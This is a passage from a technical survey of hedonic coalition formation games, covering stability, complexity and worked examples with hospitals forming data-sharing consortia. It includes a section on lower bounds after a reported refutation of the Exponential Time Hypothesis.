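Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives an example with five players around a table. In a version with simple numbers, each of hospitals 1 to 5 gives the hospital before it in the ring a value of 2, the hospital after it a value of 1, and the other two a value of −4. Any three hospitals include two that are not neighbours, and a hospital grouped with a non-neighbour gets at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, less than the 0 it gets alone. So only pairs of neighbours and single hospitals can be stable. Two neighbours who are both alone would join each other, which leaves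 only partitions with one hospital alone and two pairs, such as {1}, {2,3}, {4,5}. Here hospital 2 gets 1 from hospital 3 but would get 2 from hospital 1, and hospital 1 would also gain if hospital 2 joined it. The same happens whichever hospital is alone, so the game has no core-stable partition and no individually stable one.

### Symmetric games with an empty core

Symmetry protects a partition against single players who leave, but not against groups. Suppose six hospitals have these symmetric values:

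- 6 for the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}
- 5 for the pairs {2,3}, {4,5} and {1,6}
- 4 for the pairs {1,3}, {3,5} and {1,5}
- −20 for every other pair

No hospital can collect more than 19 from its good partners, so none accepts a group that includes a partner it values at −20. The groups of three that remain give their members the following utilities:

| Group | Utilities |
|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | hospital 1 gets 10, hospital 2 gets 11, hospital 3 gets 9 |
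| {3,4,5} | hospital 3 gets 10, hospital 4 gets 11, hospital 5 gets 9 |
| {1,5,6} | hospital 5 gets 10, hospital 6 gets 11, hospital 1 gets 9 |
| {1,3,5} | 8 each |

If {1,2,3} forms, hospitals 4 and 5 can get at most 6 each from the hospitals left over, so {3,4,5} blocks. In the same way, {1,5,6} blocks any partition that contains {3,4,5}, and {1,2,3} blocks any partition that contains {1,5,6}. The group {1,2,3} also blocks any partition that contains {1,3,5} and any partition of only pairs and single hospitals, in which nobody gets more than 6. The core is therefore empty.

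The potential function cannot prevent cycles of group departures, because a departing group ignores the losses of those it leaves behind. The partition {1,2,3}, {5,6}, {4} has a potential of 15 + 6 = 21. When hospitals 3, 4 and 5 leave to form their own group, the partition becomes {1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6}, and the potential is still 21. The hospitals can repeat this cycle forever with the same total utility, although each of these partitions is Nash-stable.

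### Deciding whether a stable partition exists

Sung and Dimitrov proved in 2010 that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete in the strong sense, which means it remains hard even if all the values are small numbers (cited in Cohen and Agmon, 2025, *Online Learning of Coalition Structures by Selfish Agents*).

A simpler reduction, which proves slightly less, shows how such arguments work. It starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum. For the numbers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 16, the game has one player for each number, and these players are indifferent to everyone. It also has two rivals, who each value a number player at its number and each other at −32. Each rival has a bait, a player whom that rival values at 7.5. The baits want to be with neither rival and do not care about anyone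 else.

In a Nash-stable partition, no bait shares a group with a rival, because the bait would leave. Each rival can therefore move to its bait's group and get at least 7.5 there. Because the numbers are whole, it will do so unless the number players in its own group are worth at least 8. The rivals cannot be together, so both will stay put only if the numbers split into two parts of 8. Here they do, as 5 + 3 and 4 + 2 + 2. If a list cannot be split equally, one rival would keep following its bait from group to group, as in the pursuit game. A fast test for whether a Nash-stable partition exists would therefore also be a fast way to solve the splitting problem.

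Under individual stability, the members of a group may refuse a newcomer, so a bait can turn its rival away and the trap no longer works. A proof for this case needs a different component, such as the ring of five hospitals, which is unstable even when newcomers need consent.

*Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (Hanaka and Lampis, 2022) proves that the question remains strongly NP-hard even when one central player is involved in every non-zero value, so that the network of values is a star. The difficulty comes partly from coalitions of players who assign each other zero value but affect which coalition the centre would like to join. The problem becomes easier if every coalition must be connected in the network, which on a star means that each player who is not with the centre must be alone. For this version, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on stars and other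 networks sufficiently similar to trees, provided the values are not too large.

Woeginger proved that the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the core. A reduction for this class has to build a game in which partitions stand for the possible choices in another problem and blocking coalitions stand for the objections to them. Woeginger's survey listed the strict core as an open problem, which Peters (2015) solved in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*. He first proved hardness for games in which each player divides its coalitions only into good and bad ones, and then imitated those preferences with additive values. The resulting games are symmetric and sparse, meaning that most values are zero, so neither restriction makes the core easier to decide.

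### Finding a stable partition in a symmetric game

In symmetric games a Nash-stable partition always exists, but finding one can take a very long time. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, show that this problem is PLS-complete. Their proof starts from the party affiliation game, where finding a stable division into parties was already known to be PLS-complete. In that game, each player chooses one of two parties and wants to be with the players it likes and apart from those it dislikes.

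A hedonic game may have any number of coalitions, so the reduction has to force the players into exactly two. One way to do this is to add two leaders who assign each other a large negative value and whom everyone else values highly. The leaders then stay apart, and every ordinary player wants to join one of them. Each player values the two leaders equally, so its choice between them depends only on the ordinary members of the two groups, as in the party affiliation game. Finding an individually stable partition is also PLS-complete, but Gairing and Savani note that the proof needs games with three or more coalitions.

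The same holds when only some groups can form. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* shows that the task is PLS-complete even if all communication goes through one central player. This limits only who can talk to whom, so two other players who cannot talk directly may still care a great deal about each other.

Players who keep making moves that benefit them may need exponentially many steps to reach stability, because each move may raise the potential by only a tiny amount. Cohen and Agmon, whose players must also learn the values by experience, avoid this by settling for approximate stability, in which players move only if they gain more than a set minimum. Suppose thirty hospitals have pairwise values between −1 and 1 and ignore any gain below 0.1. There are 435 pairs, so the potential lies between −435 and 435. Each move raises it by at least 0.1, so the hospitals make at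 most 8,700 moves. When they stop, no hospital can gain 0.1 or more by moving.

Gairing and Savani also found that a stable grouping is easy to find when members can veto a departure. Suppose everyone starts alone, and a player may leave a group only if no remaining member loses. A player joins a group only if it gains, so it must assign a positive value to at least one member. Because values are symmetric, that member also gains from the newcomer and would veto its departure, and the newcomer would veto the member's. Every player in a group of two or more therefore has a partner who would veto its departure, so each player moves at most once, and thirty hospitals make at most 29 moves. But the result can be bad for a player whose group later admits several partners it dislikes.

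For games without symmetry, Zech and Bullinger leave open how to efficiently find the short sequences of moves that lead to a contractually individually stable and individually rational partition. They trace the exponentially long sequences to particular pairs of values and show that the problem is manageable when a game has few such pairs.

### Friends and enemies

Restricting the values to two numbers can guarantee a core-stable partition. Dimitrov and colleagues introduced two such classes of games in 2006. Pagano and Schlenga (2026) define them for n players in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*. In an appreciation-of-friends game, a friend is worth n and an enemy −1, so one friend outweighs any number of enemies. In an aversion-to-enemies game, a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n, so one enemy outweighs any number of friends.

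Under the appreciation of friends, the hospitals form a directed graph with an arrow from each hospital to each of its friends. Friendship need not be mutual. A strongly connected component is a set of hospitals in which one can get from any member to any other by following arrows, and to which no further hospital can be added. The partition into these components is in the strict core.

The reason is much the same as for the top covering algorithm. If a coalition T weakly blocks the partition, some component C has members in T who have no friends in T outside C, because arrows between different components cannot form a loop. These members need all their friends from C to be in T, so T must include the whole of C, and anyone else in T would only add enemies.

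A computer can find the components in time roughly proportional to the number of arrows. If a small clinic regards a large hospital as a friend but nobody in the hospital's component regards the clinic as one, the clinic stays outside that component. The clinic would like to join, so the partition need not be Nash-stable, but its members would refuse the clinic.

In aversion-to-enemies games, an individually rational group contains only mutual friends, because a hospital would rather be alone than with even one enemy. Every member of a group of s mutual friends gets s − 1, so each hospital prefers the largest such group it can belong to. The top coalition procedure therefore gives a core-stable partition by repeatedly forming the largest group of mutual friends among the remaining hospitals. But finding the largest such group is the clique problem, which is NP-hard, and Zech and Bullinger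 note that computing a core-stable partition in these games is also NP-hard, although one always exists.

Even checking a given partition for a blocking coalition is hard, because it is at least as hard as deciding whether a network of friendships contains k mutual friends. Given such a network, we can give each player k − 2 private friends, who are also friends with each other and enemies of everyone else, and put each player in a group with its private friends. Everyone then has k − 2 friends and no enemies in their group, so a blocking coalition must consist of at least k mutual friends. Private friends have only k − 2 friends in total, so they cannot belong to one. A blocking coalition therefore exists exactly when the original network contains k mutual friends.

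### Random values

Hardness proofs rely on carefully built games, so they may not describe ordinary ones. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, draw the values at random. In large games of this kind, individually stable and contractually Nash-stable partitions exist and can be found quickly, but with high probability no Nash-stable partition exists.

A rough count for one type of partition shows why Nash stability is rare. Suppose thirty hospitals each draw a value for every other hospital independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and are divided into two groups of fifteen. A hospital is satisfied if its own group is worth more to it than the other group and more than being alone. The probability that at least one group has a positive value for it is about 3/4, and it is in the better group half the time, so it is satisfied with a probability of about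 3/8. The probability that all thirty are satisfied is about (3/8)^30, or 1.7 in ten trillion. There are 77,558,760 ways to divide the hospitals into two such groups, so the expected number of stable divisions is about 0.000013.

In a random game, the value hospital 1 places on hospital 2 is unrelated to the value hospital 2 places on hospital 1. Two hospitals with similar patients probably both benefit from training together, so games between real data holders should fall somewhere between random and symmetric.

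### Limits on the size of a group

A consortium might want at least three members so that nobody can work out what a particular hospital contributed, or at most ten so that meetings stay manageable. Bullinger and colleagues study additively separable games with a minimum and a maximum group size. Sometimes no partition satisfies these limits. For example, eight players cannot form groups of five to seven.

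When groups have a minimum size, the existence of a stable partition can depend on whether a player may leave a group that would then be too small. If it may not, symmetric games still have a Nash-stable partition, and every game has a contractually individually stable one. If it may, some games lack even a contractually individually stable partition, which is the weakest of the four notions. Suppose four hospitals must form groups of two or three. Hospital 1 and each other hospital value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. The only permitted partitions consist of two pairs, such as {1,2} and {3,4}. Hospital 3 gains by joining hospitals 1 and 2. Hospital 1 also gains, and hospitals 2 and 4 lose nothing because they value hospital 3 at 0. So nobody objects to the move, although it leaves hospital 4 alone. The other two partitions fail in the same way.

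When coalitions have a maximum size but no minimum, a contractually individually stable partition can be found quickly, and Bullinger and colleagues correct an inaccuracy in an earlier algorithm for finding one. A contractually Nash-stable partition can be found quickly if the maximum is two. For the other maximum sizes and stability notions, deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete.

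### Votes and fair totals

Players can also choose a partition by voting. A partition is popular if it never loses a majority vote against another partition, and strongly popular if it wins every such vote. Players who are indifferent between the two partitions do not count. In the game with values 3, 2 and −4, the partition {1,2}, {3} is strongly popular. It wins by two votes to none against everyone being alone, and by two to one against {1,3}, {2}, against {2,3}, {1} and against the grand coalition.

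There can be at most one strongly popular partition, since two would have to beat each other, and there may be none because majority preferences can be cyclic. Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, shows that deciding whether one exists is complete for the class PCW. This class contains the problems that reduce to finding a candidate who beats all others in pairwise votes, when there are exponentially many candidates and a logical circuit computes each voter's ratings. The reduction uses players to represent the inputs, gates and voters, and sets their values so that a partition wins every vote exactly when the corresponding candidate does. Deciding whether a popular partition exists, meaning one that loses no vote but may tie, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

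If no value is negative, strong popularity is easy to decide. The grand coalition then gives every player its maximum, so no other partition can beat it in a vote. It is strongly popular exactly when the positive values connect all the players, because every other partition then separates some player from a partner it values. That player votes for the grand coalition, and nobody votes against it. If the positive values do not connect everyone, splitting the players into the separate connected groups leaves them all equally well off, so the vote is a tie.

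Pagano and Schlenga instead consider Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the players' utilities, which is zero if any player gets nothing. One of their examples can be read as a game with two clinics and two large hospitals. Clinic 1 values hospital 2 at 4, and clinic 3 values hospital 4 at 4, but each hospital values its clinic at 0. The clinics value each other at 1, and so do the hospitals. The players in each remaining pair value each other at −10.

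The partition {1,2}, {3,4} has the highest total utility, 8, but the hospitals get nothing, so its Nash welfare is zero. It is also unstable, because the two hospitals would leave together. In {1,3}, {2,4} everyone gets 1, so the Nash welfare is 1 and the total is 4. This partition is Nash-stable and core-stable. Each clinic would prefer a hospital as a partner, but no hospital would gain by accepting.

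In symmetric games, any partition with positive Nash welfare is contractually Nash-stable, because every player gets positive utility and so has at least one partner who would be worse off if the player left. But maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard even for symmetric aversion-to-enemies games, where Pagano and Schlenga's algorithm guarantees only a result within a factor of n − 1 of the best.

### Running-time bounds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

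Some papers about these games also give lower bounds on how fast any algorithm's running time must grow. Many of these bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each.

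In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time of about 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than n. The result also refutes a strong version of the hypothesis, about clauses with more terms. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies checked their results in the proof language Lean.

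Hanaka and Lampis had used the hypothesis to show that their algorithm for Nash stability was essentially the best possible. Its running time depends on the treewidth t of the network of non-zero values, which measures how far the network is from being a tree, and on the degree Δ, the largest number of connections any player has. The time grows roughly as Δt raised to a power proportional to Δt, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of players. This can be manageable for many hospitals if each has only a few relevant partners and the network is close to a tree.

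The algorithm does not depend on the hypothesis, but the proofs that it cannot be improved do. For example, Hanaka and Lampis proved that no algorithm can have a substantially better dependence on treewidth, even when the degree is fixed, unless the hypothesis fails. Now that it has failed, such an algorithm may or may not exist. Fortnow notes that, in general, the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true even though the hypothesis is false.

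The refutation also affects a disagreement about an earlier algorithm by Peters, for which he claimed a better dependence on treewidth. Hanaka and Lampis objected that its running time would contradict the hypothesis and that its proof has a gap. The refutation removes only the first objection. The gap arises because the algorithm records which connected players near a given player share a coalition, and relies on these records to reconstruct the coalitions. But two neighbours of a player can belong to the same connected coalition through a chain of distant players, which the local records do not include. The earlier algorithm is therefore still unproven, although a different one might achieve the same speed.

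The NP-, Σ₂ᵖ- and PLS-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis. They concern polynomial running time, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is far from polynomial. The algorithm also does not directly give faster algorithms for hedonic games. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It has no practical use even for 3-SAT. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

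## Games in which the size or the average quality of the group decides

In an additively separable game, a player values a partner equally in a pair and in a group of thirty. In three other compact classes, a player's preferences depend on a property of the whole group. That property is the group's size in anonymous games, the members' average value to the player in fractional games, and the mix of two types of member in diversity games.

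### Anonymous games: only the number of members counts

In an anonymous game, each player ranks the possible group sizes from 1 to n and is indifferent between groups of the same size, so with thirty players each ranking has only thirty entries. These games suit data holders that have equal numbers of records of the same kind, because it then makes no difference which of them take part.

Suppose six such hospitals can form groups. In a group of s hospitals, the random error is proportional to 1/s, and each partner adds one unit of cost for meetings and contracts. Hospitals 1 to 3 need accurate predictions and have a total cost of 16/s + (s − 1). Hospitals 4 to 6 care less about accuracy and have a total cost of 5/s + (s − 1).

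| Group size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each of hospitals 1 to 3 | 16 | 9 | 7.33 | 7 | 7.2 | 7.67 |
| Cost to each of hospitals 4 to 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.67 | 4.25 | 5 | 5.83 |

These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each player has a favourite size and, of two sizes on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Even so, no partition of the six hospitals is Nash-stable. If they split into a group of four and a pair, for example, the group of four includes at least one of hospitals 4 to 6, and that hospital would gain by joining the pair. The other partitions fail in similar ways.

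An individually stable partition does exist, because Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that single-peaked preferences over size guarantee one. Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi (2019), in *Hedonic Diversity Games*, adapt their construction to another class. For sizes it works roughly like this:

1. Line up the players from the largest favourite size to the smallest.
2. Let them enter a group one at a time, as long as the group does not outgrow the favourite size of anyone in it, including the newcomer.
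3. Start a new group with the next player in line. Its members may move to an earlier group if they prefer it and everyone there agrees, and the next players in line can take their places.
4. Repeat until the line is empty.

Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 form the first group. Hospital 4's favourite size is two, so it starts a new group rather than becoming the fourth member of the first, and hospital 5 joins it. Hospital 6 is then alone and moves to the first group, which lowers its cost from 5 to 4.25 and the cost of hospitals 1 to 3 from 7.33 to 7. Hospital 6 would rather join hospitals 4 and 5 at a cost of 3.67, but they would refuse. If there are no ties, an earlier group takes in at most one latecomer. The latecomer will refuse anybody else because every hospital after the group's original members has a favourite size smaller than the enlarged group.

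*Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski, 2022) proves that if players have single-peaked preferences over group size, and each move benefits the player who moves and is accepted by the receiving group, the moves eventually stop at an individually stable partition. Suppose the moves formed a cycle, and let C be the smallest group that any player leaves during it. The players left behind never leave, since their group is now smaller than C, so for C to form again some player x must join them. Player x comes from a group larger than C, so its favourite size is smaller than the group it left. It never returns to a group that large, because it moves only to improve its position and can refuse newcomers, while departures only make its group smaller, so the cycle cannot close.

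If no player is indifferent between two group sizes, thirty players make at most 900 moves to larger groups and at most 27,000 to smaller ones. The partition they reach may be worse than the one given by Bogomolnaia and Jackson's construction, which always produces a partition such that no other is better for every player.

Single-peaked preferences do not protect against groups that leave together. The following example with nine hospitals translates a game by Bredereck and colleagues into sizes:

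| Hospitals | Group sizes, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 9 |
| 6 | 6, 5, 4, 7, 3, 2, 1, 8, 9 |
| 7 to 9 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 3, 2, 1, 8, 9 |

A group of eight or nine breaks up because its members would rather be alone. If no group has more than five members, hospitals 1 to 6 leave to form a group of six. If there is a group of seven, hospitals 6 to 9 leave to form a group of four. The remaining partitions have a group of six and three hospitals outside it. If at least two of the three are from hospitals 6 to 9, two of them and hospitals 1 to 5 would all rather form a group of seven. Otherwise at least one of hospitals 1 to 5 is outside, and that hospital and hospitals 7 to 9 would all rather form a group of four. The core is therefore empty.

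Without single-peaked preferences, even an individually stable partition may not exist. Bogomolnaia and Jackson found a game with 63 players that has none, and Brandt and colleagues found one with 15. In the smaller game, hospitals 5 to 15 end up together in a group of eleven and hospitals 3 and 4 in a pair, while hospitals 1 and 2 keep moving between groups. From best to worst, hospital 1 ranks the relevant group sizes 2, 3, 13, 12, 1, and hospital 2 ranks them 13, 3, 2, 1, 12.

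| Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| with hospital 2 | with hospital 1 | 2 joins the pair {3,4} |
| alone | with the pair | 1 joins the eleven |
| with the eleven | with the pair | 2 joins the eleven |
| with the eleven | with the eleven | 1 joins the pair |
| with the pair | with the eleven | 2 goes alone |
| with the pair | alone | 1 joins hospital 2 |

The last move leads back to the first row, and the receiving group welcomes every newcomer. But hospital 2 likes a group of 13 best and a group of 12 least, which is hard to explain by errors and costs. Preferences like those of the six hospitals above are more plausible for data holders, and the guarantee holds for such preferences.

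Ballester (2004) shows in *NP-completeness in hedonic games* that deciding whether a core-stable, Nash-stable or individually stable partition exists is NP-complete even if players care only about the size of their group. The core is easier here than in additively separable games because a given partition is easy to check. A blocking coalition of size s exists exactly when at least s players prefer s to their present group size, so it is enough to count these players for each s.

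Deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists stays hard even if each player simply accepts up to four sizes and rejects the rest. *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* (Boehmer and Elkind, 2019) gives a fast test for the case in which each player accepts only one size. If nobody wants to be alone, the grand coalition is Nash-stable, because its members can only leave to be alone. Otherwise, the players who want to be alone must be alone in any stable partition, so players who want a pair have somebody to join, and so on up through the sizes. A stable partition then needs enough spare players to fill the incomplete groups. For example, the pursuit game, in which one player wants to be alone and the other wants a pair, has a stable partition if we add a third player who rejects every size, because that player can fill the pair.

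### Fractional games: the average value of the members

In a fractional hedonic game, as in an additively separable one, player i has a value vᵢ(j) for every other player j. But its utility for a group S is the average

uᵢ(S) = (sum of vᵢ(j) over the other members j of S) / |S|,

where |S| is the number of members including i, who counts as zero. If all partners are worth 1, a player gets 1/2 in a pair, 2/3 in a group of three and 3/4 in a group of four. These are exactly the shares of its variance that a hospital removes by averaging with one, two or three similar hospitals of the same size. The class can also represent diluted quality. If two hospitals value each other at 1 and admit a third that both value at 0, their utility falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

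In *Fractional Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2017) use an example with six players to show how fractional games differ from additive ones. Two hospitals value each other at 1 if they are both in {1,2,3}, both in {4,5,6}, or form one of the pairs {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}. All other values are 0. In the grand coalition, each hospital has three useful partners among six members and gets 1/2. In the groups {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, each gets 2/3, and this is the only core-stable partition. With additive values, the grand coalition would be the only core-stable partition, because it gives each hospital 3 instead of 2.

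The grand coalition is still Nash-stable in this game, as in every fractional game without negative values, because a member who leaves alone gets 0 and already has at least that much. The group could still break up, since hospitals 1, 2 and 3 would gain by leaving together. Brandt and colleagues show that players who do not start in the grand coalition may cycle forever. If all values are symmetric and either 0 or 1, however, players who start alone always reach an individually stable partition.

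Majority votes change too, because the grand coalition can now lose one even when no value is negative. In the example with six hospitals, the grand coalition loses to the two groups of three by six votes to none. Deciding whether a strongly popular partition exists is easy for additive games without negative values, but Gilboa proves that it is PCW-complete for fractional ones.

If some values are negative, a Nash-stable partition may not exist, even when the values are symmetric. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Brandl, Brandt and Strobel, 2015) gives an example with four players, here hospitals. Hospitals 2 and 3 value each other at −5. Hospital 4 and each of these two value each other at 3, and hospital 1 and each of the other three value each other at 1.

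| Partition | Move | Mover's utility |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 1 joins 3 and 4 | from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| {1,4}, {2}, {3} | 2 joins 1 and 4 | from 0 to 4/3 |
| {1,2,4}, {3} | 4 joins 3 | from 4/3 to 3/2 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 3 joins 4 | from 0 to 3/2 |

The same moves occur if hospitals 2 and 3 are swapped. In every other partition, either hospital 1 is alone and would gain by joining any group, or hospitals 2 and 3 are together and would rather be alone. With additive values, {1,2,4} and {3} would be Nash-stable, because hospital 4 would get 4 where it is and only 3 with hospital 3. The potential function no longer works when players average their values, because each move also changes the number by which everyone in both groups divides.

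The ring of five hospitals has no stable partition in fractional games, just as in additive games. In 2015 it was not known whether every symmetric fractional game has an individually stable partition, and Brandt and colleagues later found one without such a partition. For fractional games in general, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether an individually stable one exists. Because of the ring, Zech and Bullinger's result implies that it is also hard to decide whether players who keep moving will reach such a partition.

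The core can be empty even if all values are symmetric and either 0 or 1. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 40 players, and another with 15 players and symmetric, nonnegative values. Deciding whether the core is empty is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether some coalition blocks a given partition is NP-complete.

A core-stable partition always exists for some networks of 0 and 1 values, such as networks without loops, networks whose shortest loop has at least five members, and networks in which nobody has more than two useful partners. One also exists when there are two kinds of hospital, only hospitals of different kinds can be useful to each other, and everyone can be paired with a useful partner. In these pairs everyone gets 1/2. In any coalition, one kind makes up at most half of the members, so the hospitals of the other kind get at most 1/2 and have no reason to leave their pairs.

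Games with an empty core may be rare in practice. Aziz and colleagues report that Weese, Hayashi and Nishikawa sampled 10 million symmetric fractional games at random and found a core-stable partition in all of them. Weese and colleagues also modelled mergers of Japanese municipalities in games with up to about 1,000 players. Their method, which repeatedly searches for a blocking coalition and lets it form, always found a core-stable partition, typically within a few hours.

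Another response is to weaken the requirement. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023) allows a share of at most ε of all possible coalitions to block. It gives fast algorithms for anonymous games and for fractional games with values of 0 and 1, and ε shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. However, the remaining blocking coalitions may be the ones most likely to form. Thirty hospitals have 4,060 possible groups of three, which are fewer than four in a million of all their coalitions, so a tolerance of one in 100,000 would allow every one of these groups to block.

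### Diversity games: the mix of two types

Aziz and colleagues also study a fractional game between bakers and millers, in which each player values everyone of the other type at 1 and everyone of its own type at 0, so each player wants its own type to make up as small a share of the group as possible. The grand coalition is always in the strict core, because a departing group with a smaller share of one type would have a larger share of the other, whose members would be worse off. A partition is in the strict core exactly when every group has the same ratio of bakers to millers, so four bakers and six millers could also form two groups of two bakers and three millers each.

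Bredereck and colleagues introduced diversity games, in which each player belongs to one of two types and can rank the possible shares of one type in its group in any order. The types could be small clinics and large hospitals. A clinic might want some large hospitals for their many records, but not so many that the shared model fits only the hospitals' patients. Players are indifferent between a group of one clinic and one large hospital and a group of ten of each, so these games ignore the benefit of more records. The next section's model with small and large holders also takes into account the number of members of each type.

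The pursuit game is a diversity game if its players are of different types, so a Nash-stable partition may not exist. Boehmer and Elkind prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even if each player accepts at most four shares and rejects the rest. The problem is manageable when one type is rare, because their algorithm takes time of about (np)ᵖ times a polynomial in n, where n is the number of players and p the number of the rarer type. With thirty players, (np)ᵖ is 3,600 if two are large hospitals and about 6 × 10²⁴ if ten are.

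Bredereck and colleagues showed that an individually stable partition exists if preferences about the share are single-peaked. Boehmer and Elkind then proved that it exists whatever the preferences, with a much simpler algorithm:

1. Find all players who like an even mix at least as much as a group of only their own type.
2. Put equal numbers of clinics and large hospitals from this list into one group, as many as possible, and leave everyone else alone.
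3. Let players who are alone join the group one at a time, whenever they want to and no member objects.

Suppose there are three clinics and two large hospitals with the following preferences, where each player would rather be with its own type than in any mix not listed:

| Player | Shares of large hospitals, best first |
|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 2/3 and 1/2 equally, then 0 |
| Clinic 2 | 2/3, 1/2, 0 |
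| Clinic 3 | 1/4, 0 |
| Hospital 4 | 2/3, 1/2, 1 |
| Hospital 5 | 2/3, 1 |

Clinics 1 and 2 and hospital 4 accept an even mix, so the algorithm starts with clinic 1 and hospital 4. Hospital 5 joins them and raises the share of hospitals to 2/3. Clinic 2 would also like to join, but the share would fall back to 1/2 and hospital 4 would object. Clinic 3 does not want to join, so clinics 2 and 3 each stay alone.

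To see why the result is stable in general, suppose the large hospitals that accept an even mix run out first. Every large hospital that is still alone then prefers being alone to pairing with a clinic, so no mixed pair can form. Two players of the same type gain nothing by joining each other, because the share stays the same. Members of the large group like it at least as much as being with only their own type, and they have agreed to every change since they joined. No member gains by leaving to pair with a lone player of the other type. The original members started with an even mix and like the present one at least as much. A large hospital that joined later likes an even mix less than being alone, and no lone large hospital would accept a clinic that joined later.

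The algorithm can miss a partition that everyone prefers. Boehmer and Elkind give an example with four clinics and one large hospital, in which everyone likes the grand coalition best. No clinic accepts an even mix, so the algorithm leaves each player in a group of one. The algorithm of Bredereck and colleagues finds the grand coalition here, but in other games it does worse than the simpler algorithm. Letting the players choose their own moves is not a reliable alternative. Brandt and colleagues show that moves with the receiving group's consent can cycle in diversity games, even if everyone starts alone and has single-peaked preferences without ties.

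Preferences over fractions can encode preferences over sizes, because a group of one clinic and s − 1 large hospitals has a share (s − 1)/s of large hospitals. The core can be empty in these games, since the example of nine hospitals with an empty core is a diversity game with seven large hospitals and two clinics. Deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete. If there is only one large hospital, a core-stable partition always exists. The large hospital forms its favorite group among those that every member likes at least as much as being alone, and the remaining clinics stay alone. Any blocking coalition would have to include the large hospital, which cannot do better.

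The guarantee of individual stability does not extend to three types. If each player in the three-player cycle is its own type, the cycle is a game about the mix of three types with no individually stable partition. Boehmer and Elkind show that with five or more types, deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-complete. A network of clinics, regional hospitals and university hospitals is therefore not guaranteed an individually stable partition unless its members' preferences meet some further condition.

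| Class | Nash stability | Individual stability | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | may fail even with single-peaked preferences; NP-complete to decide | guaranteed with single-peaked preferences; otherwise NP-complete to decide | may be empty even with single-peaked preferences; NP-complete to decide |
| Fractional | guaranteed without negative values; otherwise NP-complete to decide | guaranteed without negative values; otherwise may fail even with symmetric values, and NP-complete to decide | may be empty even with symmetric values of 0 and 1; Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide |
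| Diversity, two types | may fail even with single-peaked preferences; NP-complete to decide | always guaranteed, and quick to find | may be empty even with single-peaked preferences; NP-complete to decide |

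## Hospitals that average their estimates into one model

Donahue and Kleinberg derive the players' preferences from a statistical problem, whereas the classes of game described so far take them as given. A hospital's ranking of groups therefore follows from how many records each member holds. In uniform federation, the simplest arrangement they study, every member uses the weighted average of the group's estimates unchanged.

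### The expected error

Suppose each hospital wants to know how many days its own patients take, on average, to recover from an operation. Hospital j has n_j records and estimates this number by their mean. Two quantities describe the problem:

- μ is the sampling noise, the variance of recovery times among the patients of one hospital, averaged over hospitals.
- σ² is the variance of the hospitals' true averages.

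The examples below use μ = 10 and σ² = 1 unless stated otherwise. With these values, patients typically differ from their hospital's average by about three days, and hospitals differ from the overall average by about one day.

A hospital's error is the expected squared difference between the estimate it uses and its own true average. A hospital working alone with n_j records has an error of μ/n_j, so a hospital with 5 records has an error of 2. In a group with N records in total, the error has two parts.

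1. Noise. Member i's estimate has a random error with variance μ/n_i and enters the average with weight n_i/N, so it contributes (n_i/N)² · μ/n_i = μn_i/N². Over all members this adds up to μ/N.
2. Bias. Even without noise, the group would estimate a mixture of its members' true averages and not hospital j's own. Each partner i pulls the mixture towards its own average, which contributes (n_i/N)²σ². Hospital j's own peculiarity has too little weight in the mixture, which contributes ((N − n_j)/N)²σ².

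The expected error is therefore

error of j = μ/N + σ² · [sum of n_i² over the partners + (N − n_j)²] / N².

More records always reduce the noise. The bias is smaller if the partners are many and small, because their differences partly cancel, and larger if most of the records come from elsewhere. If S is the sum of n_i² over all members, including j, the same formula becomes

error of j = μ/N + σ² · (1 + S/N² − 2n_j/N).

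Only the last term differs between members of one group, so the member with more records has the lower error. Member j's error minus member k's is 2σ²(n_k − n_j)/N.

### Three hospitals

The formula gives the following errors for hospitals 1, 2 and 3. The partition {1,3}, {2} is missing because hospitals 1 and 2 have the same number of records in every column.

| Partition | 5, 5 and 5 records | 5, 5 and 25 records | 25, 25 and 25 records |
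|---|---|---|---|
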